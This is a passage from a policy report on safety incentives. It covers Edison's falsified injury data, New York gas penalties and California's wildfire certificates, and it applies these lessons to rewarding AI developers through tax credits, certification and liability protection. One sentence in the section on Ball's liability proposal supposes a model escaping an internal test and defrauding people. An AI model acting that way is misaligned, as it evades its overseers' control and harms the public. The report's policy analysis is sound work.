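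Edison's auditors looked into the first letter and concluded that any problems were inadvertent. A second letter in November 2003 alleged that managers had implicitly told planners to enter wrong numbers and that senior executives knew. Edison then hired outside lawyers and told the commission in March 2004. Edison also decided to check the other data behind its rewards, and by July it had found enough missing first aid cases to begin a full investigation of its injury records.

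The commission's own review in 1999 had left the injury scheme unchanged, although Edison had already reported fewer first aid cases than recordable injuries. The discovery depended on employees willing to write letters, but the commission noted that 62% of Edison's employees said fear of retaliation would stop them from reporting unethical behaviour.

### What it cost Edison

The California Public Utilities Commission's *CPUC Penalizes Edison $146 Million for Falsifying Data* (2008) announced these sums:

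| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Refund of customer satisfaction rewards | $28 million |
| Refund of injury rewards | $20 million |
| Refund of money for staff bonuses | $32.7 million |
| Customer satisfaction rewards requested but forgone | $20 million |
| Injury rewards requested but forgone | $15 million |
| Fine | $30 million |
| Total | $145.7 million |

The refund for staff bonuses is another case of false data affecting later payments. Customers fund these bonuses through their bills, and the commission had based the amount for 2003 to 2005 on what Edison paid out in 1999 and 2000.

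Only the fine, about a fifth of the total, was a punishment. The rest was money Edison had to return or never received. If p is the probability of detection, a company that claims $83 million in false rewards and risks a $30 million fine can expect to gain (1 − p) × 83 − p × 30 = 83 − 113p, in millions of dollars. This is positive unless p is above about 73%. The calculation leaves out legal costs and damage to the company's reputation, and it assumes honest results would have earned nothing. Even so, it suggests the fine was too small to deter a company that expected not to be caught.

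The enforcement staff wanted much harsher penalties: fines of up to $102.2 million, plus another $35 million, the maximum penalty under the injury scheme for all seven years. They argued that Edison should not benefit from uncertainty it had created. The commission rejected the scheme penalties as "too speculative", because nobody could reconstruct the true injury rate. Under any scheme that penalizes bad results, a company with a terrible record may therefore do better by falsifying it than by reporting it, unless the fine for falsification is larger than the penalty avoided.

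### New York's penalties for gas companies

The New York Public Service Commission's *Order Releasing Report and Providing Guidance on Response* (2016) lists several measures of gas safety: pipe replacement, the backlog of unrepaired leaks, damage from excavation, and emergency response, which is the share of leak and odour calls that a crew reaches within 30, 45 and 60 minutes. The state also charges companies for violating its gas safety rules. Each company's rate plan, the multi-year agreement that governs its prices, sets its own targets for these measures.

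Most of these are leading indicators, which the state hopes will predict explosions and deaths. Actual disasters are too rare to be the basis for yearly rewards and penalties. The New York State Comptroller's *Pipeline Safety Oversight (Follow-Up)* reports 207 pipeline incidents and 24 deaths between 1997 and 2016, or about ten incidents and one death a year for the whole state. That is far too few to tell whether a company with a good record was careful or lucky.

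The penalties vary widely between companies. PHMSA, the federal pipeline safety regulator, reviews New York's programme every year, and its *2021 Gas State Program Evaluation* (2023) gives the charges for rule violations in basis points. New York State Electric & Gas was charged 37.94, Niagara Mohawk 32 and Con Edison only 1.94. If these are points of return on equity, as is usual, 37.94 would cost a company with $1 billion of equity about $3.8 million. Customer service penalties can be larger. Finger Lakes Daily News' *NYSEG Penalized $11M for Failure to Meet Customer Service Standards* reports that New York State Electric & Gas faced an automatic penalty of $11.2 million for its 2024 service.

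These charges seem to have partly replaced ordinary fines. PHMSA's *2020 Gas State Program Evaluation* (2022) records 75 compliance actions against pipeline operators in 2020 but no civil penalties, because the state used the performance charges instead. The state imposed no civil penalties in 2021 either. It can still fine operators, so the scheme legally adds to the existing regulation rather than replacing it. The charges may also be the stronger sanction, since the state's civil penalties in 2019 totaled $727,500 across several operators. But a regulator that stops using its older powers could find them harder to use later, for instance against a violation that no metric covers.

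Like Edison, New York's gas companies report their own figures. The state commission acknowledged that its oversight depends on those figures being accurate, and in 2013 it ordered an outside audit of the nine largest gas and electric utilities. Overland Consulting made about 2,000 requests for documents and held more than 200 interviews. It concluded that the companies' data were generally accurate, but it made 164 recommendations on gas safety alone. The companies had no written procedures for calculating their gas safety figures, and they had sometimes included or left out data by mistake. Overland also recommended a procedure for finding emergency calls recorded with a response time of zero or less.

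The audit is fairly good evidence that New York did not have a problem as large as Edison's. However, an auditor who compares a company's filings with its records can find arithmetic errors and missing paperwork much more easily than events that nobody wrote down. Edison's auditors had the same difficulty with first aid cases.

### Did the penalties make gas safer?

The available figures suggest that safety improved. Daily Energy Insider's *New York utilities improved electric reliability, gas safety, electric safety, customer service* reports that, according to the regulator's annual reviews for 2017, the utilities had "substantially improved" on excavation damage, emergency response, leaks and rule violations. PHMSA's *2022 Gas State Program Evaluation* (2024) notes that the number of leaks repaired in the state fell from 212 to 197 per 1,000 miles of pipe, or about 7%. Fewer repairs are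 an improvement only if there are fewer leaks to repair. The number of leaks scheduled for repair also fell, from 106 to 96, so the companies were probably not just postponing the work.

These improvements have other possible causes. Replacing old cast-iron pipe reduces leaks whether or not companies are penalized for them. In December 2013 the state ordered gas companies to submit emergency plans that took account of best practice, which could have shortened response times by itself. Overland's audit recommended changes to which calls the companies counted and how precisely they timed them, so part of the change in the figures between 2015 and 2017 could also come from new methods of measurement.

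A comparison group would help with some of this. A researcher could take the change in New York and subtract the change over the same period in states with similar pipes and no such penalties. If leaks fell by 7% in New York and by 5% in those states, the penalties could account for about 2 percentage points of the drop. The comparison is feasible because gas companies across the country file annual reports with PHMSA. The researcher would still have to ask why New York adopted penalties when it did, because if it acted after an unusually bad period, some improvement would have followed anyway.

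Each rate plan in New York has its own targets, so comparing companies within the state would avoid differences between states. But a regulator may set the toughest terms for the worst performers, which have the most room to improve, and this could make the incentives look more effective than they are. Studies of a change in the whole regime, such as a move to price caps, don't isolate the effect of adding safety incentives either, because the underlying rules change at the same time.

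Even a well-chosen comparison group would have given the wrong answer for Edison. Its reported injuries fell by 69%. If injuries at similar utilities had fallen by 20%, a researcher would have attributed the remaining 49 percentage points to the incentive. Subtracting the trend elsewhere removes the effects of better equipment or a weak economy, but not any effect of the incentive on reporting. To measure real safety, a study needs an outcome that someone other than the company records, such as hospital admissions for workplace injuries or fire department calls for gas leaks.

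### Who else can see the event

Penalties still tempt companies to cheat, since avoiding a $1 million penalty is worth as much as earning a $1 million reward, but they tempt only companies that would otherwise miss the target. A reward also tempts a company whose true record is already acceptable, because each injury it hides may bring it closer to a payment.

The larger difference between Edison's scheme and New York's is probably in what people outside the company can see:

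| Measure | Outsiders who may know of the event | Who supplies the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Edison's injuries | The employee's own doctor | The company |
| Emergency response | The person who called | The company |
| Excavation damage | The excavator who hit the pipe | The company |
| Leak backlog | A neighbour who smells gas | The company |
| Rule violations | State inspectors | The state |

A regulator that doubts a response time can call the customer who reported the leak. Excavation damage has a further check, because excavators must ask where pipes are buried before they dig. UDig NY (2026), which handles these requests, publishes the number of damages per 1,000 requests. The gas companies still file the damage reports, but they don't control the number of requests. A contractor who breaks a pipe because the gas company marked it in the wrong place also has little reason to keep quiet.

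Rule violations are even harder for a company to understate, because inspectors find them. New York's inspectors spent about 3,225 working days on inspections in 2022. The leak backlog is the measure most like Edison's injury count. Overland found that the companies needed to define what counted as a leak and to keep a list of every leak still open at year-end. Without that list, a company could meet its target by reclassifying unrepaired leaks.

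AI developers are more like Edison than like a gas company, because often only a developer's employees know when a model behaves dangerously in an internal test, and the developer decides whether the event counts as an incident. Rewarding developers for having few such incidents would give staff a reason to choose the milder classification. Harm to another company or to the public is easier to confirm, because the victim can report it too. A government could therefore require developers to report both kinds of incident but tie money only to those that someone outside the developer can verify.

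## Did incentives make California's utilities prevent wildfires?

Wildfires are much harder to hide than the workplace injuries that Edison under-reported. Since 2019 California has offered to shield its electricity companies from part of the cost of the fires their equipment starts if they plan against fires and tie executives' bonuses to safety. The companies now do far more to prevent fires than they did a decade ago. But in January 2025 the Eaton Fire killed 19 people near Los Angeles. Edison knows of no plausible source of ignition other than its own equipment. Its parent company's chief executive earned 20% more that year than the year before.

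Coby Joseph's *Case study* (2023) examines these companies to inform safety standards for AI developers. The situations have a lot in common. Three companies serve most of the state, they can't eliminate the risk of wildfire, and for years nobody knew how large it was or which remedies worked. Joseph spent about 65 hours on the research and interviewed four people, two of whom had worked for or advised the state's wildfire regulator. He warns that such experts may be biased in the regulator's favour, so their views are worth checking against state documents.

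### The years before the certificate

Joseph estimates that safety standards took five to ten years or more after the danger was clear to have a real effect on every company. In 2007 equipment belonging to San Diego Gas & Electric started a fire that killed two people and destroyed more than 1,500 homes. The next year, campaigners asked the California Public Utilities Commission to make utilities report every fire they started and map the most dangerous areas. The commission required the reports in 2014 and the maps in 2018. In 2012 it ordered Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric to write fire prevention plans, but it let Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the largest of the three, decide whether it needed one. PG&E decided it didn't and submitted a six-page summary.

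In 2017, PG&E's equipment started 17 of the 21 major fires in Northern California, and the legislature then required every utility to submit a wildfire plan. Before the first plans were due, an old PG&E power line started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in 2019, facing claims of up to $30 billion.

The San Diego company improved its fire prevention after 2007, but the other two fought most new rules until they had disasters of their own or the legislature intervened. The commission was poorly placed to overrule them because it had no specialist in wildfire prevention between 2008 and 2018. AI regulation has a small advantage because California began collecting incident reports from developers before any comparable disaster.

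### How a company earns the certificate

The 2019 law, Assembly Bill 1054, created a yearly safety certificate. The Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, usually called Energy Safety, issues it. Section 8389 of the California Public Utilities Code sets seven conditions, which come down to these steps:

1. The company writes a wildfire plan, which covers how it will build, maintain and operate its lines, and Energy Safety approves it.
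2. It agrees to follow the recommendations of a safety culture assessment. An outside contractor surveys and interviews staff, and managers rate their own company on 22 points.
3. Its board sets up a safety committee with relevant experience and reports to the state on safety.
4. It ties executives' incentive pay to measurable safety results, limits guaranteed cash, and defers a significant part of their pay for at least three years.
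5. It carries out the plan and reports on its progress every quarter.

If the company documents all this, Energy Safety must issue the certificate, normally within 90 days. The certificate lasts a year. It is an unusual incentive to add to regulation because most of the conditions concern preparation rather than results, so a company can still qualify after a year of severe fires.

### What the certificate is worth

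California courts hold a utility liable for property damage from a fire that its equipment starts, even if the company did nothing wrong. The 2019 law kept this rule but created a $21 billion Wildfire Fund, which pays a company's claims above $1 billion a year or above the insurance it must carry, whichever is greater. The commission later decides whether the company acted reasonably, and a company that did not must repay the fund.

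The certificate is worth a great deal of money to the company. The commission presumes that a certified company acted reasonably unless someone shows otherwise, and the law caps what the company must repay if it acted unreasonably. A company that has no certificate or that consciously disregarded safety must repay the full amount. Energy Safety's *Energy Safety Issues Certificates to PG&E, SCE, SDG&E, and BVES* stresses that a certificate does not shield a company from liability or establish that it took every possible precaution.

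Let L be what the fund paid, K the cap on repayment, and p₀ and p₁ the chances that the commission finds the company unreasonable without and with a certificate. If K is smaller than L, the certificate saves the company on average:

saving = p₀ × L − p₁ × K

Suppose L is $9 billion, K is $4 billion, p₀ is 50% and p₁ is 30%. The saving is $4.5 billion − $1.2 billion = $3.3 billion. If the company has a one-in-fifty chance of such a fire each year, the certificate is worth about $66 million a year, several times the $10 million limit on Michigan's outage scheme. These numbers are only illustrative, but the experts Joseph interviewed also thought the certificate was very valuable. They expected that if a company was refused one, its share price would fall immediately and its credit rating would probably fall too.

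The same calculation shows a weakness in the scheme. The certificate rewards a company for preparing by making a fire $3.3 billion cheaper for its shareholders. This may be a good exchange for the public if the certificate's conditions are demanding, but if they are easy to meet, the company has less reason to prevent fires than it had before.

Edison expects to pay for little or none of the damage from the Eaton Fire, according to Petersen (2026), in *Wildfire victims decry state law protecting utilities from cost of disasters*. Edison International's *2025 Annual Report* records only $15 million in claims and expenses for the fire that year. Survivors argue that the law protecting utilities has gone too far. In September 2025 the governor signed the California Legislature's *SB 254* (2025), which Edison welcomed as a way to strengthen the fund without raising customers' rates. Since then,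 the debate has been over who should bear the remaining risk. Mark Toney, who heads the consumer group TURN, called a permanent cap on shareholders' liability "completely unacceptable" and wanted customers' liability capped instead.

### What Edison's executives were paid

The 2019 law most clearly affected the bonus formula. Edison International's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) shows that safety and resilience goals made up 10% of the company's bonus score in 2018, 30% in 2019 and 45% in 2020. By 2025 their share was 50% at the parent company and 55% at the utility. According to a bill digest on LegiPlex, California law bars electricity companies from charging customers for their officers' pay, so shareholders now pay for these bonuses.

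Edison calculates an executive's bonus as salary × target percentage × individual score × company score. For 2025, the bonus for Pedro Pizarro, the parent company's chief executive, was $1,417,041 × 135% × 100% × 140%, or about $2.68 million. The 140% company score means Edison beat its targets by a wide margin. It scored 75 points on its safety goals alone, against a target of 50.

One of those goals was to limit the number of fires that Edison's equipment started in high-risk areas. The company would get no points for 45 ignitions, 6 for 37 and the maximum of 12 for 29. It recorded 29 in the year of the Eaton Fire, so it received all 12 points.

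This was possible because the goal counts fires and ignores the damage they do. If Edison scored the goal in proportion, as its other scores suggest, each ignition between 37 and 29 was worth 0.75 points, or about $14,000 of Pizarro's bonus. A fire that destroyed a town would cost him no more under this goal than one that a crew put out in an hour. The California State Auditor's *Electrical System Safety* (2022) gives figures for fires caused by electrical power that show how little the number of fires reveals about the damage:

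| Year | Fires | Acres burned | Share of all acres burned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 270 | 3,000 | 1% |
| 2017 | 408 | 250,000 | 54% |
| 2018 | 297 | 247,000 | 23% |
| 2019 | 304 | 84,000 | 65% |
| 2020 | 335 | 59,000 | 4% |

There were only 10% more of these fires in 2018 than in 2016, but they burned about eighty times as much land. Acres burned or deaths would also be a poor basis for yearly pay, because the worst fires, like New York's gas explosions, happen too rarely to measure a utility's safety from year to year.

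Edison's scorecard also allows deductions for a serious injury to the public from a system failure. For 2025 it listed "no qualifying events", while the investigation into the fire continued. A committee of the board then used its discretion to cut the bonuses of three top executives by about 40%, which cost Pizarro $1.07 million. The company said the cut was not a judgement on their performance. Pasadena Now reported that the committee had reduced pay because of a wildfire only once before, after the 2018 Woolsey Fire, when some executives lost their whole bonus. Section 8389 allows a pay structure to deny all incentive pay after a fatal fire but doesn't require it. Energy Safety approves the structure of executive pay and leaves the amounts to the company.

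Despite the cut, Pizarro's total pay rose to $16.6 million, according to *Edison executive pay soars despite devastating Eaton fire* (Petersen, 2026). Steven Powell, the president of the utility, received $6.5 million, up from $3.9 million. Most of an executive's pay lies outside the bonus. Pizarro's target pay was 9.15 times his salary, made up of the salary itself, a bonus of 1.35 times salary and long-term share awards of 6.8 times salary. Safety goals determined half the bonus, or about 7% of his target pay, and the ignition count determined less than 1%.

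Petersen links the higher pay to Edison's profit, which more than tripled in 2025, and attributes the profit to the 2019 law and higher electricity rates. The company's accounts suggest that the main cause was its recovery of past costs from wildfires and mudslides in 2017 and 2018. The net result from those events went from a loss of $493 million in 2024 to a gain of $2.96 billion in 2025, a change larger than the whole increase in profit. The bonus formula leaves this change out but counts core earnings, which also beat their target.

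Edison argues, with some justification, that share awards are themselves an incentive to prevent fires. Its shares fell 26% within days of the January 2025 fires, a loss of nearly $8 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Edison Says It Found No Issues on Lines Near Eaton Fire* (2025). By February 2026, the awards its top executives held before the fires were worth nearly 40% less. But a share price also rises when a company cuts costs or wins higher rates, and a risky cut can look like good management for years. Michael Wara, one of the experts Joseph interviewed, would make executives wait ten years or more for some of their pay. A similar delay might suit AI developers that pay staff largely in shares.

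### Liability moved companies more than penalties did

The experts told Joseph that liability to fire victims had influenced the companies much more than regulators' penalties had. The sums make this plausible. PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over the Camp Fire, and the court fined it only $3.5 million because the law limits such fines. The commission's largest penalty, also for that fire, was $1.9 billion. The claims that drove PG&E into bankruptcy were up to sixteen times that penalty.

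However, regulators had hardly tried penalizing utilities before a fire. In 2014 the commission gave its staff the power to fine utilities for safety violations, but the State Auditor found that by November 2021 the commission had not issued any penalty for a violation found in an audit. In 2021 it fined one utility $2.5 million for nearly 55,000 violations of an order to inspect its poles, or about $45 per violation. The year before, it had found about 2,400 similar violations in one district audit and issued no penalty. The experts were therefore comparing very large liabilities with penalties that were small or came only after a disaster. Their comparison doesn't show that a large, predictable fine for a missed inspection would fail.

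Liability didn't work on every company either. The same rule had applied to all three utilities since 1999, and the San Diego company responded to it, but PG&E did not do enough. One reason may be that the commission took ten years to rule that the San Diego company was at fault for the 2007 fires. Until then, the others could hope that customers would pay for such fires. Another is that shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so the risk of a $60 billion loss deters a $30 billion company little more than the risk of a $30 billion loss. The price rules also worked against safety, because a utility could keep the money it saved on maintenance long before any fire.

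The limit on what shareholders can lose also applies to AI developers, at least for the worst accidents. Developers may also have less to fear from liability than utilities do. Investigators can often trace a fire to a particular power line, but it could be much harder to prove that a particular model caused an injury or a cyberattack.

### A certificate that is hard to refuse

By 2023 Energy Safety had never refused a certificate. Joseph suggests the agency hesitates to refuse one because California depends on the utilities. A refusal would raise a company's borrowing costs and its risk of bankruptcy, and customers might pay for both through their bills. He expects a similar problem with AI if governments and businesses come to depend on a few developers.

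State documents confirm that the office was lenient. In 2020 it certified the three largest companies although it had identified "serious deficiencies" in each of their wildfire plans. A court-appointed monitor found that PG&E had done most of its extra tree-trimming for 2019 in the less dangerous parts of its high-risk areas, and had done none of the enhanced inspections it had planned for transmission structures in the most dangerous areas. Energy Safety mentioned these findings in the letter that granted PG&E its certificate.

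But dependence on the company is only part of the explanation. The law requires Energy Safety to issue a certificate to any company that meets the conditions, which do not include having carried out earlier plans successfully. Energy Safety also judges compliance too late for the finding to matter. It published its conclusion that PG&E had failed to substantially comply with its 2020 plan in February 2023, more than two years after that plan had ended.

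The auditor asked the legislature to require a company to have substantially completed a past plan before it could receive the certificate. The legislature had not acted by October 2022, according to the California State Auditor's *Report 2021-117 Recommendation Responses* (2022). The version of section 8389 in force since September 2025 still doesn't require this, though it does require a company to be carrying out its current plan.

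Energy Safety defended its leniency by arguing that a stricter standard would have meant years of rejected plans, and that without an approved plan nobody could hold a company to its promises. It also thought that using the certificate to punish past failures would weaken the certificate as an incentive to invest. The first argument is strong for a new regime, when companies don't yet know how to write a plan and the regulator doesn't yet know how to judge one. It is weaker after several rounds, and the office did become stricter, requiring companies from 2021 to fix critical problems before it approved their plans. One expert described the process to Joseph as "a negotiation, not a binary decision", and several said the companies worried a great deal about failing.

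A smaller penalty for poor compliance would be easier to use than refusing a certificate. For example, the legislature could raise a company's repayment cap by a fifth for each year the company failed to carry out its plan. The company would keep its certificate and probably its access to credit, but it could have to repay more.

### One regulator for safety and another for prices

Energy Safety approves the wildfire plans, but the commission decides how much money a company can collect from customers to carry them out. Energy Safety can also recommend that the commission fine a company, but can't impose fines itself. The legislature separated the two agencies' jobs partly because it no longer trusted the commission with safety. Joseph's experts thought that the new office had built expertise by concentrating on one risk.

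The arrangement can also give a company conflicting instructions. In 2023 PG&E wanted to put many more power lines underground, which nearly eliminates their fire risk but is very expensive. The commission was considering smaller budgets and had not decided how much PG&E could recover for that year, and one expert told Joseph the company had slowed its safety spending while it waited. Burying lines also suited a utility's usual incentive to build, since utilities earn a return on what they build but not on tree-trimming. An Edison study found that a dollar spent covering bare wires reduced wildfire risk four times as much as a dollar spent burying them.

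AI developers have no price regulator, so they would not have to wait for permission to spend. AI regulation could more easily repeat the split in enforcement. If one agency certified an AI developer's safety and another had to impose the penalties, the first could find a violation and the second could fail to penalize it.

### Has the risk fallen?

The companies and the state both report large improvements. PG&E had 40% fewer reportable ignitions and a third straight year without a major fire from its equipment, according to Quartr's *PG&E (PCG) Proxy filing summary* (2026). Southern California Edison's *Interagency Annual Public Briefing on Safety Culture and Public Safety Power Shutoffs* (2026) lists more than 7,170 miles of newly covered wire and 1.9 million inspections in high-risk areas since 2018. More than 85% of Edison's main distribution lines in the most dangerous areas are now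 covered or underground. In 2020, all six of the state's investor-owned utilities together had strengthened only 1,540 miles of line, and nearly 40,000 miles of bare line remained in dangerous areas.

The Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety credits its guidelines with shifting the companies' focus from compliance to reducing risk. Its *Energy Safety Approves 2025 Wildfire Mitigation Plan Update* (2024) still lists 15 areas in which PG&E had to improve. All the experts Joseph interviewed agreed that oversight was much more effective than it had been several years earlier.

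The incentives' contribution to this is harder to isolate because the certificate arrived together with a new regulator, compulsory plans, PG&E's bankruptcy and billions of dollars from customers for safer equipment. Ignitions also vary with the weather, and companies can prevent them by cutting off the power. Utilities did this 67 times between 2013 and 2021, affecting more than 3.6 million customers. One company also changed its equipment settings in 2021, which caused over 600 unplanned outages. These measures probably prevented fires, but they shifted part of the burden of safety to people who lost their electricity.

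The Eaton Fire may have started on a type of equipment that the scorecard largely left out. Pizarro has said that a leading theory involves a century-old transmission line that had been unused for 50 years and may have briefly carried current again. Edison's 2025 wildfire goals rewarded covering wires, burying lines, trimming trees and completing inspections, but not removing idle lines. Petersen reports that Edison had also fallen behind on maintaining its ageing transmission lines. Edison denies negligence, and as of March 2026 the state had not published its findings on the cause.

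## How could an AI developer be rewarded when no regulator sets its prices?

California rewards its electricity companies for wildfire planning mainly with protection from liability, which a state can offer without controlling prices. A government could reward AI developers the same way, or it could use taxes, its own purchases, fines and inspections. Most of the available rewards pay for spending money or following a procedure, and few depend on whether the models turn out to be safe:

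| Reward | Who bears the cost | What triggers it | Law it would sit on | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credit for safety research | Taxpayers | Qualifying spending | Tax code | Spending |
| Purchase credit | Taxpayers | A customer buys a certified system | Tax code | Whatever the certificate requires |
| Government contracts | Taxpayers, if safer systems cost more | Certification or a good record | Federal purchasing rules | Mostly procedure |
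| Reduced fine | The treasury | A breach by a company that had made extra commitments | EU AI Act | Procedure |
| Partial liability protection | Victims of misuse | Certification | State tort law | Procedure |
| Lighter or faster review | The public, if the review misses a fault | Certification or a good record | EU AI Act, state audit rules | Procedure |
| Lower insurance premium | The insurer | The insurer's estimate of the risk | Liability and insurance law | Predicted results |
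| Refundable deposit | The developer, until the refund | A period without a specified harm | A new statute beside the existing duties | Results |
| Executive pay | Shareholders | The company's scorecard | Company law | Whatever the scorecard counts |

### Tax credits for safety research

In *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, makes the strongest case for rewards. He first argues that Washington treats AI as a race with China, so any mandate meets organised opposition, but senators can vote for a tax credit without restricting American companies. He also thinks rewards would be useful even if Congress were willing to regulate, because nobody yet knows enough about making models safe to write good mandates. A subsidy would pay people to learn how to make them safe. Courts could later treat the practices that worked as the standard of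 reasonable care in negligence cases, and legislators could make them compulsory.

Arbel and the tax scholar Mirit Eyal propose a tax credit for safety research in a companion paper, *Racing to Safety*. Their model is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a credit for work on rare diseases and preceded hundreds of new approvals. Arbel argues that a credit can influence even companies with plenty of money, because drug companies had plenty too and the credit changed where they spent the next dollar. With a 20% credit, for example, a research director choosing between two $10 million projects would pay only $8 million for the safety project. Arbel notes that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but left it with 1% or 2%. With so low a starting point, a fairly small credit could make a large difference to the team.

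The drug precedent is less helpful than it looks. The Orphan Drug Act also gives a company seven years of exclusive sales, so we can't attribute all those approvals to the tax credit. And a drug usually qualifies because it treats a disease that affects fewer than 200,000 Americans, which officials can check. It is much harder to check whether a company trained a model to make it safer or to improve it in other ways.

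Arbel calls this the most serious objection to his proposal. Studies have found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capability, even when the developer has done no specific work on safety. For instance, training a model to follow instructions makes it more useful and also less likely to do things its user didn't want. Arbel replies that the companion paper includes attestation and audits, and that developers already have every reason to invest in capability, so it would be irrational for them to risk their reputations on an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy.

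This is a good answer to the worry that companies would divert the money, but they could also profit by relabelling work they were going to do anyway. Suppose a developer spends $200 million on undisputed safety research and $1.8 billion on training that makes its models both more capable and better behaved. If it persuades the tax authority that half of the $1.8 billion was safety research, a 20% credit pays it an extra $180 million without any change in its research. Because the training really does improve behaviour, the claim might not even embarrass the company.

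Congress could limit the credit to increases in spending, as it does with the regular federal research credit, but a company could still relabel a little more spending each year. Congress could also write a short list of eligible work, such as outside testing for dangerous capabilities. That would be easier to audit, but it would exclude the unexpected ideas that Arbel wants the credit to encourage.

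### Purchase credits, government contracts and medals

Arbel would also give a tax credit to customers who buy certified AI systems. His example is a credit of 10% of the price of each token, the unit of text by which developers usually charge. If two developers each charge $100 for the same amount of use, customers of the certified one pay $90 after the credit, and its rival must cut its price or get certified to compete. Foreign developers would have the same incentive. Arbel says American energy-efficiency credits led Korean appliance makers and Japanese carmakers to redesign their products.

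The developer's gain depends on how many rivals qualify. If all the large developers earn the certificate, none has a price advantage, but the treasury still pays 10% of their eligible sales. Developers would still have some incentive to keep the certificate, because one that lost it would become more expensive than the others. However, the credit is hard to reconcile with Arbel's description of his measures as low-cost. It would also have Palo Verde's defect, since it would grow with sales.

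Government contracts are cheaper for taxpayers when the government needs the software anyway. Arbel proposes an "AI Safety Charter" that would give developers with good safety records priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, simpler compliance and access to government data for safety research. His precedent is Operation Warp Speed, which used federal buying power to speed up the development of COVID-19 vaccines. Agencies would also weigh price, performance and their other requirements, so a safety preference might decide only close contests.

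Developers may also hesitate to share a safety method because competitors can copy it for free. Arbel would let the inventor patent the method but require the inventor to license it on fair terms at a modest royalty, so competitors would pay for the reward.

Arbel's cheapest proposals rely on prestige. He suggests a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year and a public leaderboard for safety research. He cites the Baldrige Award for quality management, which carries no cash prize and which a government-commissioned analysis credited with benefits about 820 times its costs. He also cites the Voluntary Protection Programs of the federal workplace safety agency, whose members have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. That comparison is weak evidence, because a workplace generally needs a below-average injury rate to get full membership. Arbel thinks that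 a company can't fake its way to the top of a leaderboard. But a leaderboard that relied on benchmarks would have the same problem he describes for tax credits, and the most capable model could rank first for safety.

### Smaller fines and lighter inspections

The EU's AI Act already contains a small reward for voluntary commitments. Under Article 101, when the European Commission fines the provider of a general-purpose model, it must consider the commitments the provider made in a voluntary code of practice, as well as how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The Act doesn't specify how much a commitment reduces the fine, so a provider can't calculate the benefit in advance.

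A reduced fine helps a company only if it breaks the law and gets caught. If the chance of a fine in a year is p, the fine is F and the reduction is d, the expected benefit is p × d × F. With a 10% chance of a €300 million fine and a reduction of one third, this is €10 million a year. The Act also refers to commitments "made", and the Commission would have to decide for itself how to treat a company that made commitments and didn't keep them.

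Providers may get more from the code's other benefit, which is that they can rely on an approved code to show that they comply with the Act until formal technical standards exist. This could save them a lot of argument with the regulator. The American workplace safety programme offers a similar benefit by exempting its members from routine scheduled inspections.

Faster review is harder to offer in the United States because none of the three state laws makes a developer wait for approval before releasing a model. A legislature would have to create a delay before it could reward companies by shortening it. Illinois could let a developer with a good record have its outside audit every two years instead of every year, but that would remove part of an existing duty, so it would do more than add an incentive to the law.

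### Certification in return for legal protection

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a much larger reward. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that later turned his idea into model legislation. His scheme would work like this:

1. A government commission licenses several private bodies that write safety and security standards.
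2. A developer chooses one and applies for certification. It can also stay out.
3. The private body audits the developer once a year and can withdraw the certificate.
4. While certified, the developer is immune from tort claims (private lawsuits over injury or damage) for harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
5. The commission audits the private bodies and can revoke their licences.

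The protection doesn't apply to a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. A developer also remains liable for its own use of a model, for example if a model escapes from an internal test and defrauds people. Ball offers weaker versions in case legislators find full immunity too generous. Immunity could end at $500 million of property damage, or certification could create only a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut. California's certified electricity companies have a similar presumption.

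Ball mainly argues that AI will be a foundation for nearly everything else, like electricity or the telephone network. If a customer uses electricity to commit a crime, nobody can sue the power company for it. Since people could use AI for almost any purpose, a court might find almost any misuse foreseeable. He also points out that only about half of the compensation awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the federal vaccine injury programme.

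The comparison with electricity is the weakest part of Ball's argument. A power company can't tell what a customer is doing with its current, but an AI developer can often see its customers' requests and refuse them. Ball himself says that only the developer can take primary responsibility for some tasks, including monitoring for illicit requests. Unlike the federal vaccine programme, his scheme also has no fund to compensate victims, so anyone who couldn't recover damages from the person who misused the model would bear the loss.

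Ball proposes a way to discourage developers from all choosing the most lenient private body. If the commission revoked a body's licence, every developer that body had certified would lose its immunity, including those that had done nothing wrong. This would give developers a reason to avoid bodies with bad reputations. But California's officials have been reluctant to refuse even one electricity company a safety certificate, and a commission might be more reluctant still to expose several of the country's leading AI companies to lawsuits at once.

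The first laws to follow this model are far more cautious. Connecticut's 2026 AI law creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organisations. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law and AI, explains that certificates from these organisations would help a company in court but not shield it completely.

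California's SB 813 began as a proposal close to Ball's. It would have shielded developers from tort liability if they met an accredited body's standards. The version the governor signed on 9 September 2026 gives them much less protection. If someone claims that an AI system caused harm, the court must treat an audit of the system to a recognised standard as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). American courts already treat compliance with industry custom roughly this way, so the provision may change little. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, says that using a verification organisation is voluntary and that the framework starts on 1 January, but the state has until January 2028 to write the rules for choosing these organisations.

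The final amendments also removed a two-tier system of standards. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version had a minimum standard based on existing law and an advanced standard for systems that substantially exceeded it. A state could have rewarded safety beyond the legal minimum by tying payments to the advanced standard.

### Who pays the certifier?

In these schemes, the developer typically chooses and pays the organisation that judges it. LawAI objects that this gives certifiers a financial reason to be lenient. A certifier that earns $3 million a year from one developer may lose the contract if it reports a serious problem, and it couldn't easily replace the client because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

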